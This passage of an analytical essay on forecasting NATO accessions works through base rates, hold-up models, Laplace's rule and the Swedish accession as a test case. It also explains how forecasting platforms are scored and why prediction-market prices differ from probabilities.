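- **The chance of a hold-up, h.** The allies have signed protocols on six occasions since 1997 and a serious hold-up followed once, in 2022. One of six gives 2/8, or 25%.

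If there is a holdout, the dispute must end and the other allies must also finish. Treating these as independent, the chance that the protocol takes effect in time is

P = 0.625 × [(1 − h) + 0.33 × h]

With h at 25%, this comes to 52%, almost the same as the 51% from the smooth curve. This method takes more steps, but it lets a forecaster change h for a particular candidate. The table also includes a deadline of 500 days, by which all six ordinary cases had finished.

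| Chance of a holdout | In force within 365 days | In force within 500 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | 88% |
| 10% | 58% | 82% |
| 25% | 52% | 73% |
| 50% | 42% | 58% |
| 100% | 21% | 29% |

Raising h by ten points lowers the forecast by about six points with the 500-day deadline, but by only about four with the 365-day deadline, because ordinary slowness already causes many failures. Studying who might hold out is therefore more worth a forecaster's time when the deadline is long. When it is short, parliamentary calendars matter nearly as much.

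The inputs are weak. As explained earlier, the seven blocks are neither independent nor a fair sample. Leaving out the unusually urgent round of 2022 would lower the ordinary figure from 62.5% to 57%. Such changes move the result by no more than a few points for moderate values of h. But for a candidate that has an open quarrel with an ally, the 33% matters most, and it is based on the least evidence.

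In this model, delay without any news is only weak evidence of a holdout. Suppose the protocol is still not in force on day 300 and there is no news about why. By then 3/8 of ordinary cases would have finished, and about 1/8 of cases with a holdout. Bayes' rule raises h from 25% to only 32%, and the chance that the protocol takes effect in the remaining 65 days is 30%. But if every other ally has deposited and the last one has published a list of demands, h is practically 100% and the ordinary process is over. Holdouts end at a rate of one per 341 days, so the chance of a settlement within 65 days is 17%.

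The product rule for independent allies, set out earlier, also estimates the probability of accession by the deadline, but it requires a separate probability for each of the 32 allies. The mixture requires only one for the group and one for the possible holdout, so it is easier to use early in a round. Once only a few allies remain, it is better to estimate each one's probability separately.

### Countries without an invitation

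Now suppose that the country in the example has not been invited. It has to get through every stage before the deadline, so its chance of joining is a product:

P(invited) × P(protocol signed, given an invitation) × P(in force, given signature) × P(joined, given entry into force)

Each factor is conditional on the stage before it, so multiplying them doesn't assume that the stages are independent. This matters because allies that invite a country quickly usually sign and ratify quickly too.

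Each stage also takes time, and this is where forecasts most often go wrong. Montenegro's accession talks alone took about two months to begin after its invitation, according to L24's *Seimas ratified the Protocol to the North Atlantic Treaty*. The shortest times since 1997 are six days from invitation to signature and 264 days from signature to entry into force, which add up to 270 days. A prepared candidate can join the day the protocol enters into force. Finland, the fastest country to complete every stage, took 279 days.

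Even at Finland's speed of 279 days from invitation to accession, a country invited after 1 March 2027 would miss a deadline of 5 December 2027. Only an invitation in the first 86 days of the 365-day forecast period would leave enough time, so a forecaster needs to estimate the chance of an invitation in those three months rather than in the whole year.

This estimate assumes a 20% chance of an invitation each year, spread evenly over the days. The allies issued invitations in six of the thirty years from 1997 to 2026, so 20% is the rate at which they invited any country, and it is generous for a particular one. The estimate also uses a longer deadline, 5 December 2028, which is 731 days away. Counting back from that deadline by the time each past round took from invitation to membership gives the last day on which an invitation would be early enough at that round's pace.

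| Round | Days from invitation to membership | Last useful day for an invitation | Chance of an invitation by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 279 | 452 | 24% |
| Albania, Croatia | 363 | 368 | 20% |
| 2004 round | 494 | 237 | 13% |
| Montenegro | 551 | 180 | 10% |
| Czechia, Hungary, Poland | 612 | 119 | 7% |
| Sweden | 617 | 114 | 7% |
| North Macedonia | 625 | 106 | 6% |

The next accession could resemble any of the seven, so the forecast is the average of the last column, about 13%. Invitation and accession must both happen within the same two years. The 36% chance of an invitation within two years is therefore almost three times too high as a forecast of membership, even though all seven rounds went from invitation to membership in less than two years.

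The error is worse with the 365-day deadline. Only Finland and the pair of Albania and Croatia went from invitation to membership within 365 days, and Albania and Croatia would have needed an invitation within two days to meet the deadline. The average probability is 0.7%, while the shortcut of multiplying 20% by two in seven gives 6%.

Constant daily rates fail here for the same reason. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) studied Polymarket questions about the same event with different deadlines. It split each price into the chance that the event happens by the last deadline and the chance that, if it does, it happens by an earlier date. On 21 February 2026, for example, traders put the chance of a US strike on Iran at 75% by the end of the year and 20% by 28 February. This implies that a strike, if it came by the end of the year, had about a 27% chance of coming within the week.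 Only about an eighth of the information in the prices concerned timing.

To estimate a price for a date between two deadlines, Fan and colleagues assume that an event that hasn't happened yet is equally likely on each remaining day. This is reasonable for an air strike, which can come at any time. In the accession example, it would turn a 13% chance within two years into 6.5% within one, nine times the figure from the stage calculation. An accession can't happen in the first months however strongly the allies want it, so a forecaster given a price for 2028 should not scale it down in proportion to get one for 2027.

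For a named candidate, the chance of an invitation can be split into the chances of the steps leading to it. *Why Ukraine's Bid for NATO Membership Remains So Divisive* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that Ukraine's bid returned to the centre of discussion in December 2026, as governments negotiated security guarantees for the country. As an illustration, suppose there is a 50% chance of a settlement in the coming year, a 20% chance that a settlement leaves membership open, and a 50% chance that the allies then agree on an invitation within another year. Together these give a 5% chance of an invitation, which would probably come in the second year. Accession would take at least another 279 days, so there is almost no chance of Ukraine joining by the end of 2028.

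Splitting a forecast into too many stages can make the final probability too low. Five stages at 70% each multiply to 17%, and adding three more at 70% lowers the result to 6%, even if the forecaster has learned nothing new. It helps to include only stages that can fail separately, and to estimate the probability of each one assuming all the earlier ones have succeeded. For instance, if Russia and the United States had accepted a settlement that included Ukrainian membership, the holdouts among the allies would face much stronger pressure than they do now.

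### The yearly rate

Some questions name no country and ask only whether NATO will gain a member by the end of next year. The obvious base rate is the share of past years in which a country joined. NATO (2024) lists the year of each enlargement, and no country has joined since the last one listed. New members joined in 7 of the 28 years from 1999 to 2026, or 25%.

Laplace's rule gives 8/30, or 27%, but when the record is a stretch of time and not a list of separate cases, the result depends on how that time is divided into trials. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) describe two imaginary seismologists who have seen no earthquake for ten years and want the probability of another ten years without one. Treating the decade as a single trial gives 2/3, while treating it as ten yearly trials gives 11/21, or 52%. The answers differ because each choice of trial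 implies a different initial assumption about how common earthquakes are.

Sevilla and Erdil's corrected formula does not depend on the unit of time. After S events in T years, the chance of no event in the next t years is (1 + t/T)^−(S+1). If the forecaster started the record at the first event, that event carries no information, and the exponent becomes −S. Counting accessions from 1999 is a case of this, because 1999 is when the first new members since the Cold War joined. The chance of at least one accession in the next year is then

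1 − (1 + 1/28)^−7 ≈ 22%

A forecasting account on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's site applies a daily version of Laplace's rule to any question. It adds one to the number of past events, divides by the number of days on record plus two, and compounds that daily probability over the days left. With the seven accession dates since 12 March 1999, the formula gives a 25% chance of at least one accession in the year to 5 December 2027.

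These methods agree because they all use the same input. That input leaves out the most useful fact, which is that the 28 years fall into two groups.

| Situation on 1 January | Years, 1999–2026 | Years in which a country joined |
|---|---|---|
| A signed protocol was waiting for completion | 7 | 7 |
| No protocol was waiting | 21 | 0 |

Countries joined in every year that began with a signed protocol and in no other year, so the 25% is an average of 100% for those years and 0% for the rest. It can also depend a good deal on the start date. From 1950 onwards, countries joined in 10 of 77 years, or 13%.

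No protocol is pending in December 2026, and none of the 21 past years that began this way brought an accession. Laplace's rule therefore gives a 1/23 chance for 2027, or about 4%, which is probably too high. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* explains that the rule usually exaggerates the chance of something that has never happened, because it starts from a 50% chance in the first period. Even without that record, a forecaster would know that an invitation, a signature, 32 approvals and a deposit rarely fit into twelve months.

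That article proposes replacing 1/(N + 2), where N is the number of periods without the event, with 1/(N + M + 2), and choosing M so that the starting probability is reasonable. With M at 50, the starting probability is about 2% and the result is 1/73, or 1.4%. The stage calculation, which used the record of invitations, gave 0.7%. Both are far below the 25% from the calendar.

The same table shows that the yearly rate is too low when a protocol is pending. On 1 January 2023, Finland and Sweden had signed protocols and 28 allies had approved them, so a forecaster using 25% for "at least one new member this year" would have been as wrong in the other direction. All seven years that began with a protocol pending brought a new member, which gives an estimate of 8/9, or 89%. But those years include 1999, which began after every ally had approved, and 2024, which began eighteen months after Sweden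 signed. For a protocol signed only weeks before the year begins, like the one in the example, 89% is too high, and the durations since signature give a better estimate.

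## What forecasters and markets said, and how they did

Sweden's accession is the best available test of these methods. From May 2022 to March 2024, forecasting sites and a prediction market ran questions on whether Sweden would join by successive deadlines.

### Closing forecasts

Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, ran four of the main questions. It opened *Will Finland and/or Sweden become members of NATO before 1 January 2023?* (2022) nine days after the two countries applied. It then asked *Will Finland and/or Sweden become members of NATO before 1 July 2023?* and, a month after Finland joined, *Will Sweden become a member of NATO before 1 October 2023?* (2023). The last question, *When will Sweden become a member of NATO?* (2023), let forecasters spread their probabilities over four periods.

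The table also includes the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question about the Vilnius summit and two Metaculus questions, the second of which is *Will Sweden join NATO before 2025?*

| Platform | Deadline | Forecasters | Closing forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Open | 1 January 2023 | 345 | 94% neither country | Neither |
| Good Judgment Open | 1 July 2023 | 183 | 97% Finland only | Finland only |
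| RAND Forecasting Initiative | 11 July 2023 | – | 3% Sweden joins | No |
| Good Judgment Open | 1 October 2023 | 160 | 4% Sweden joins | No |
| Metaculus | End of 2023 | 1,168 | 1% Sweden joins | No |
| Good Judgment Open | A choice of periods | 110 | 93% January–March 2024 | January–March 2024 |
| Metaculus | End of 2024 | 167 | 99% Sweden joins | Yes |

Every crowd finished with at least 93% on what happened, but this is weak evidence of skill because the answer is usually clear by the time a question closes. The small probabilities left on other outcomes are not reliable either. Good Judgment Open's last question closed at 16:30 UTC on 7 March 2024, five minutes after Sweden's prime minister handed over the accession documents, and the crowd still gave 7% to later dates. Some forecasters had probably not returned to update their estimates.

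Forecasts made months earlier are more informative, and the sites' scores give some evidence of their accuracy. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for each possible answer. On a yes-or-no question, it runs from 0, for a perfect forecast, to 2. The site also lists its most accurate forecasters by how far their scores fell below the median participant's.

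On the October 2023 question, the best forecaster's score was 0.507 lower, and so better, than the median. Scores cannot go below 0, so the median participant must have averaged at least 0.507. Answering 50% every day would have scored 0.5. Although the crowd closed at 4%, the typical forecaster did no better than that over the preceding five months.

The same reasoning applies to the site's February 2022 question on whether any country would advance in the accession process that year. The best forecaster beat the median by 0.728, so a typical participant did at least as badly as someone who held 60% on "no" throughout. The question closed at 100% "yes".

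Polymarket ran eight markets on whether Sweden would join NATO, each with a different deadline. A Yes share paid one dollar if Sweden joined by the deadline and nothing otherwise, so people often read a price of 15 cents as a 15% chance. The figures come from Struct, a site that displays Polymarket trades.

| Deadline | Total traded | Price of Yes in the last 25 trades | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
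| 31 May 2023 | $626 | 1–33¢ | No |
| 12 July 2023 | $107,000 | 1–3¢ | No |
| 31 August 2023 | $271,000 | 0.1–3.4¢ | No |
| 31 October 2023 | $62,000 | 0.1–15¢ | No |
| 31 December 2023 | $18,000 | 0.1–8.5¢ | No |
| 31 January 2024 | $61,000 | 0.1–2¢ | No |
| 29 February 2024 | $370,000 | 0.1¢ | No |
| 31 March 2024 | $55,000 | 99.7–99.9¢ | Yes |

These prices have the same weakness as the closing forecasts, since most come from shortly before each deadline. Early prices can be even less reliable. In the May 2023 market, Struct lists a trade at 33 cents in which the buyer spent $37, so that price came from two people rather than the wider market.

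### What the Metaculus score shows

Metaculus gives the crowd a Baseline score of −181.9 on *Will Sweden join NATO before 2024?*, and that number can be turned back into a probability. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the formula for a yes-or-no question, where P is the probability on the outcome that happened:

Baseline score = 100 × (log₂ P + 1)

A forecast of 50% scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. The average across all yes-or-no questions was +13 as of November 2023, but the crowd scored −181.9 on whether Sweden would join in time. This means the crowd put, on average, about 14% on the correct answer (log₂ P = −2.819, where P is the probability given to that answer) and 86% on Sweden joining in time.

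Metaculus scores the forecast at every moment and averages the scores, so the 14% is a geometric mean of the crowd's probabilities, which low values pull down strongly. A crowd that put 5% on "no" half the time and 40% the other half would have an ordinary average of 22.5% but a score of about −182. The crowd may therefore have been very confident of "yes" in some months and only hopeful in others.

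If the crowd held its closing forecast of 99% on "no" for the last quarter of the time the question was open, it must have held the equivalent of 93% on "yes" for the other three quarters to score so low.

Most individuals did worse than the crowd forecast, a median that gives more weight to recent predictions. The crowd's Peer score, which compares it with the other forecasters, was +14.4. This means its probability for the right answer was about 15% higher, in relative terms, than the typical participant's, which was therefore nearer 12% than 14%.

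The conversion from score to probability doesn't work for questions that resolve early. The Metaculus crowd scored +20.6 on whether Sweden would join before 2025, which the formula converts to a 58% probability of "yes". That is too low, because Sweden joined in March 2024 and Metaculus scores every day between an early resolution and the scheduled close as 0. Even a crowd certain of "yes" throughout would have scored far below 100.

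Metaculus also warns that you can learn little from scores on single questions. The Swedish questions were close to being a single question, because they all depended on when Türkiye and Hungary would approve Sweden's membership. The crowd was badly wrong about Sweden, but its score there is not evidence that it is usually wrong.

### What the base rate gave in July 2022

A forecaster could have worked out a base rate for the same question on 5 July 2022, when the allies signed Sweden's protocol. The end of 2023 was 544 days away, and all five rounds since 1997 had gone from signature to membership in less time, the slowest in 451 days. With five successes in five, Laplace's rule gives 6/7, or 86%.

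That figure equals the crowd's average. Forecasting it for the whole life of the question would have scored −181, within about a point of the crowd's result. The crowd had more than a thousand forecasters and weekly news from Ankara and Budapest, but did no better than a fraction calculated from five old cases.

Counting from the invitation gives a different estimate, 43%, which would have scored +19. The deadline was 550 days after the allies invited Sweden, and only two of the five rounds had gone from invitation to membership that quickly, so Laplace's rule gives 3/7. Montenegro took 551 days, and the estimate would have been 57% if it had joined two days earlier.

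The 43% forecast was also closer to the truth for a bad reason. Earlier candidates had taken between 97 and 210 days to get from invitation to signature, but Sweden had just done it in six. Counting from the invitation therefore included a delay that Sweden had already avoided. Counting from the signature was the better method, even though it gave the worse forecast.

Both counts left out the possibility of a holdout. The mixture described earlier can include it, using only what was known in July 2022. Four long blocks were on record, by Greece, France, Slovenia and Bulgaria, and only Slovenia's had ended within 544 days, so Laplace's rule gives a 2/6, or 33%, chance that a hold-up ends in time. None of the five signings since 1997 had led to a serious hold-up, so the same rule gives a 1/7 chance of one. As in the earlier mixture, any hold-up must end in time and the other allies must also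 finish in time. If h is the chance of a holdout, the forecast is therefore 6/7 × [(1 − h) + h/3]. With h at 50%, it is 6/7 × 2/3 = 4/7, or 57%.

| Method | Chance that Sweden joins before 2024 | Baseline score if held throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Five rounds, from signature | 86% | −181 |
| The same, with a 14% chance of a holdout | 78% | −116 |
| The same, with a 50% chance of a holdout | 57% | −22 |
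| Five rounds, from invitation | 43% | +19 |

A forecaster had good reasons to put the chance of a holdout well above 14%, because the warning signs described earlier, such as the lack of a promise to ratify in the Madrid memorandum, were already public. But the three governments had just signed a deal, and most observers thought it had settled the matter. An even chance of a holdout would have been defensible, though that number is easy to pick in hindsight. Even then, the forecast for "yes" would have been above 50%, so nobody should have expected a forecast based on the record to favor "no" in July 2022.

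The bigger mistake came later, as the evidence changed. The next table tracks two mechanical forecasts for the same deadline. The first counts only the ordinary rounds that lasted at least as long as Sweden's had so far. The second treats Sweden's accession as a hold-up and uses the rate at which Türkiye's and Hungary's blocks had ended so far. The second forecast starts when Finland joined, because no block had ended before then.

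| Date | Days left | Ordinary rounds | Hold-up rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July 2022, signature | 544 | 86% | – |
| 14 October 2022, only two allies left | 443 | 86% | – |
| 4 April 2023, Finland joins | 271 | 83% | 55% |
| 10 July 2023, Vilnius agreement | 174 | 80% | 33% |
| 29 September 2023 | 93 | No cases left | 16% |

By 29 September 2023 Sweden had waited 451 days, as long as the slowest earlier round since 1997. A forecaster who relied on the ordinary record would have dropped from 67% to zero that day, because the record contained no longer wait. The hold-up rate declined steadily and was much closer to the truth from April onwards. Its exact percentages mean little because it rests on one resolved case, Finland's, but the downward direction was clear, and by the spring of 2023 anyone could see that the two remaining allies were bargaining.

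Even the poorer method would have beaten the crowd if applied consistently. A forecaster using it would have relied on how long ordinary rounds took from signature, then, once the wait had outlasted them, assumed it would probably last as long again. The average score to the end of 2023 would have been about −117, or about −85 if the forecasts had started on 1 January 2023. The crowd was therefore more confident, on average, than either past accessions or the time already elapsed could justify.

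Official optimism probably explains some of the gap. In July 2023 the Wilson Center's *Türkiye Moves to Unblock Sweden's NATO Membership* reported that Erdoğan would drop his opposition, which could easily have seemed like the last obstacle. In October GZERO Media pointed out that Finland's bill had passed the Turkish parliament in 13 days, a single precedent that suggested early November for Sweden's. According to Haltiwanger's *Sweden is confident it will finally become a NATO member*, Sweden's foreign minister thought at the end of November that Turkish approval could come "within weeks". It came eight weeks later, after the deadline.

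Forecasters did better with a wide window than with a specific date. Before the Turkish vote, OSW wrote that the two ratifications might take weeks or months but would presumably be complete before the Washington summit of July 2024. Both were complete four months before the summit.

### What counts as joining

Sweden missed one deadline by a week because of the steps that follow a parliamentary vote. Polymarket's market for 29 February 2024, the most heavily traded of the eight, paid out only if Sweden had "officially joined NATO as a full member state" by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time. Hungary's parliament approved Sweden's membership on 26 February, but Sweden did not become a member until 7 March (Fortune, 2024), so the market resolved as No.

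Traders had enough information to foresee this. On 18 February ANSA (2024), the Italian news agency, reported Orbán's promise to ratify at the start of the spring session and gave 26 February as the probable date. That left three days for Hungary's head of state to sign the act, for the document to reach Washington, and for Sweden to complete its steps. In the nine other cases listed earlier with dates for both vote and deposit, only one ally had completed its part in three days, which gives a probability of 18% by Laplace's rule. The true chance was lower still because Hungary's presidency was vacant until 5 March.

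An earlier Hungarian vote would have changed the result. Six opposition parties called an emergency session for 5 February, but Fidesz boycotted it (Ulm, 2024, *Boycott in Hungarian Parliament over Sweden's NATO Bid*). If Fidesz had attended and approved Sweden's accession, and the paperwork had taken ten days, as it did after the 26 February vote, Sweden would have joined in mid-February.

News coverage can blur the difference between approval and membership. Improve the News' *Hungary Ratifies Sweden's NATO Accession*, a digest of the vote, includes a commentary that already calls Sweden "part of the Atlantic Alliance". The next table shows how five differently worded questions about Sweden's accession would have resolved with a deadline of 29 February 2024.

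| Question | Date it happened | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will the allies decide to invite Sweden? | 29 June 2022 | Yes |
| Will the last undecided parliament approve? | 26 February 2024 | Yes |
| Will the protocol enter into force? | 7 March 2024 | No |
| Will Sweden become a member? | 7 March 2024 | No |
| Will NATO raise the Swedish flag at its headquarters? | 11 March 2024 | No |

The question "Will all allies ratify?" could belong in the second or third row, depending on whether "ratify" means the votes or the deposits.

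Questions that don't name countries can be unclear about which ones count. While Finland and Sweden were waiting to join NATO, Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten ran a forecasting contest that asked about new countries joining. Readers asked whether these two counted as new, since their accession protocols had been signed but they were not yet members. The contest question's outcome depended on the answer, because Finland joined in April 2023 and no country besides these two was close to joining.

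Deadlines tied to an event can move. The RAND Forecasting Initiative would have extended its question if the allies had postponed the Vilnius summit, whereas Polymarket's market on the same summit had a fixed deadline of 12 July, according to Struct. RAND's question also closed before the summit began, while Polymarket's market closed at the end of the second day. If Sweden had joined at the summit, the two would have resolved in opposite ways.

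Prediction markets also need a way to settle the outcome. Polymarket's main source for the Swedish markets was NATO's list of member countries, with other credible sources as a fallback. If the source is ambiguous, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on the outcome, according to Orrery's *Will Sweden join NATO by July 12?*. NATO membership rarely needs such a vote because a country deposits its instrument of accession on a specific date and in a specific place. Rules are harder to write for other subjects. Bloomberg Government's *Uncertain Bets on Greenland, Venezuela Test Prediction Markets* (2026) describes the trouble exchanges have with contracts such as one on whether the United States would acquire sovereignty over Greenland.

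Polymarket's rule requires Ukraine to become a "full member state". A peace deal that gave it security guarantees by treaty, or some form of partial membership, would not satisfy the rule, however close to membership politicians said it was.

### Why a price is not a probability

Polymarket opened a market on 5 November 2025 on whether Ukraine would join NATO by the end of 2026. In May 2026 traders bought and sold Yes at 4.2 to 4.8 cents, according to Struct's *Ukraine joins NATO before 2027?*. By the middle of the year Accrue's *Ukraine joins NATO before 2027?* listed Yes at 4 cents. The latest price, from August 2026 or soon after, was about 3 cents for Yes and 96.7 cents for No, according to Polymarket's *Ukraine joins NATO before 2027?* (2025). By then traders had exchanged $1.24 million.

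Ukraine's chance of joining NATO by the end of 2026 was far below 3% to 5%. Even at Finland's record pace of 279 days from invitation to membership, Ukraine would have needed an invitation by 27 March 2026, and it did not get one. From April onwards, a Yes share could pay out only if NATO members reached the consensus they lacked and then admitted Ukraine faster than any country since the Cold War. One in a thousand would have been a high estimate of that chance.

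The price stayed above that because traders had little to gain by correcting it. A trader who thinks Yes is too expensive buys No. In mid-May, a No share cost 95.5 cents and would pay one dollar after 230 days if Ukraine did not join, a gain of 4.7%, or about 7.6% a year. But the money is tied up until then. If the trader could earn 4% a year in a safe account, a No share that was certain to pay out would be worth only 97.6 cents, so Yes would cost 2.4 cents even if everybody knew that Ukraine would not join.

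The table repeats the calculation for all three prices. The dates are approximate, and the 4% is an assumption.

| Date | Price of Yes | Gain on No by 31 December | Gain as a yearly rate | Price of Yes if the chance were zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 May 2026 | 4.5¢ | 4.7% | 7.6% | 2.4¢ |
| 30 June 2026 | 4.0¢ | 4.2% | 8.4% | 2.0¢ |
| 31 August 2026 | 3.3¢ | 3.4% | 10.6% | 1.3¢ |

Interest accounts for about half of the price in May and less than half in August. The rest compensates traders for their trouble and for risks such as a disputed resolution or a platform failure. Most of the trades Struct lists for May were worth less than $20, and a trader who put $1,000 into No would have made only $47 by the end of the year. Buyers of Yes may also enjoy a cheap bet on a dramatic event, or hope to resell if a headline pushes up the price.

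The distortion does not shrink near the deadline when measured as a yearly rate. On 5 December 2026, with 26 days left, buyers of No could earn about 15% a year if Yes were priced at 1 cent. But they would make only one cent per share, which is why such prices can linger. A forecaster should treat a price of a few cents on a distant deadline as a ceiling on the probability, and look at the remaining steps toward accession to estimate how far below it the probability lies.

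A market's payout rule can move its price even further from any probability. Struct also lists a Polymarket market on whether Jesus Christ will return before the release of the video game Grand Theft Auto VI. Traders had exchanged $11.7 million on it, and No was priced at 51 cents, which puts Yes at about 49. The most likely explanation for the near-even prices is a rule that splits the money evenly if neither event happens by a set date.

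Alexander takes a more favourable view of market prices in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. He cites a market with $6 million in it that priced the chance of Iran's supreme leader losing power by the end of the month at 20%, and he thinks its several thousand traders had probably arrived at the best probability available. The argument is strong for that market, because a month's interest on a 20-cent share is trivial and a trader who knew better could make a lot of money quickly. Neither is true of a 3-cent share that pays out in seven months. Heavy trading alone doesn't solve that problem, as the Grand Theft Auto market shows.

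### Experts and base rates

Like the Swedish crowd, experts in earlier research struggled to beat a simple count. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, collected thousands of political forecasts from specialists over two decades. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues write in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that those specialists "had trouble beating base-rate extrapolation" on changes of leader, policy shifts and economic indicators. The specialists also struggled to outdo experts from other fields. The paper rejects the popular version of this finding, that experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

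The paper tests forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years away. Specialists and generalists estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997, how likely borders were to change. The last outcomes became known in 2022. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

A follow-up paper, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, measures the difference by the area under the curve. This is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the event happened than to one where it did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

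On nuclear weapons, specialists scored 0.98 for accuracy on forecasts five years ahead and 0.97 on forecasts 25 years ahead, while generalists fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both groups fell from 0.86 to 0.75 over the same range. Specialists gave Pakistan, North Korea and India chances of 71% to 75% of declaring nuclear weapons within 25 years, while generalists gave them just over 50%. Specialists were wrong about Iran, which they gave a 52% chance.

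Tetlock and colleagues adopt an explanation from the political scientist Daniel Treisman, who argues that expertise helps most when causes are fairly regular, because anyone can forecast very regular outcomes and nobody can forecast very irregular ones. A country needs a known set of technical means and motives to build a nuclear bomb, whereas each border dispute has its own history.

Ordinary NATO ratification is regular enough to forecast mostly from a table of past durations, but specialists may do little better than anyone else at guessing when a hold-up will end. Expertise should be most useful for spotting a hold-up early, as OSW did for Sweden in May 2022. No study has tested this on accessions, and the paper on long-range forecasts had small samples and a crude measure of expertise.

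Forecasters also miscalculate the chance that an event will happen by a deadline. Tetlock and colleagues describe two shortcuts people use when a risk builds up over several periods. Some add the chances together, which gives too high a figure, and others give the same figure however long the period is, which is too low. If an event has a 10% chance of happening each month, its chance over six months is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, whereas adding gives 60% and ignoring the length of time gives 10%. The correct formula applies only when the monthly chance is constant, so it suits a hold-up better than an ordinary ratification.

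The follow-up proposes testing whether a checklist of well-defined steps can give non-specialists some of the specialists' skill, as checklists have done in surgery and aviation. Accession suits such a test because its steps are public. In the summer of 2023, a checklist for Sweden would have covered which allies had yet to deposit their ratifications (Türkiye and Hungary), whether they had published demands (Türkiye had), who could meet those demands (partly the US Congress), and when the parliaments concerned would next sit (not before the autumn).
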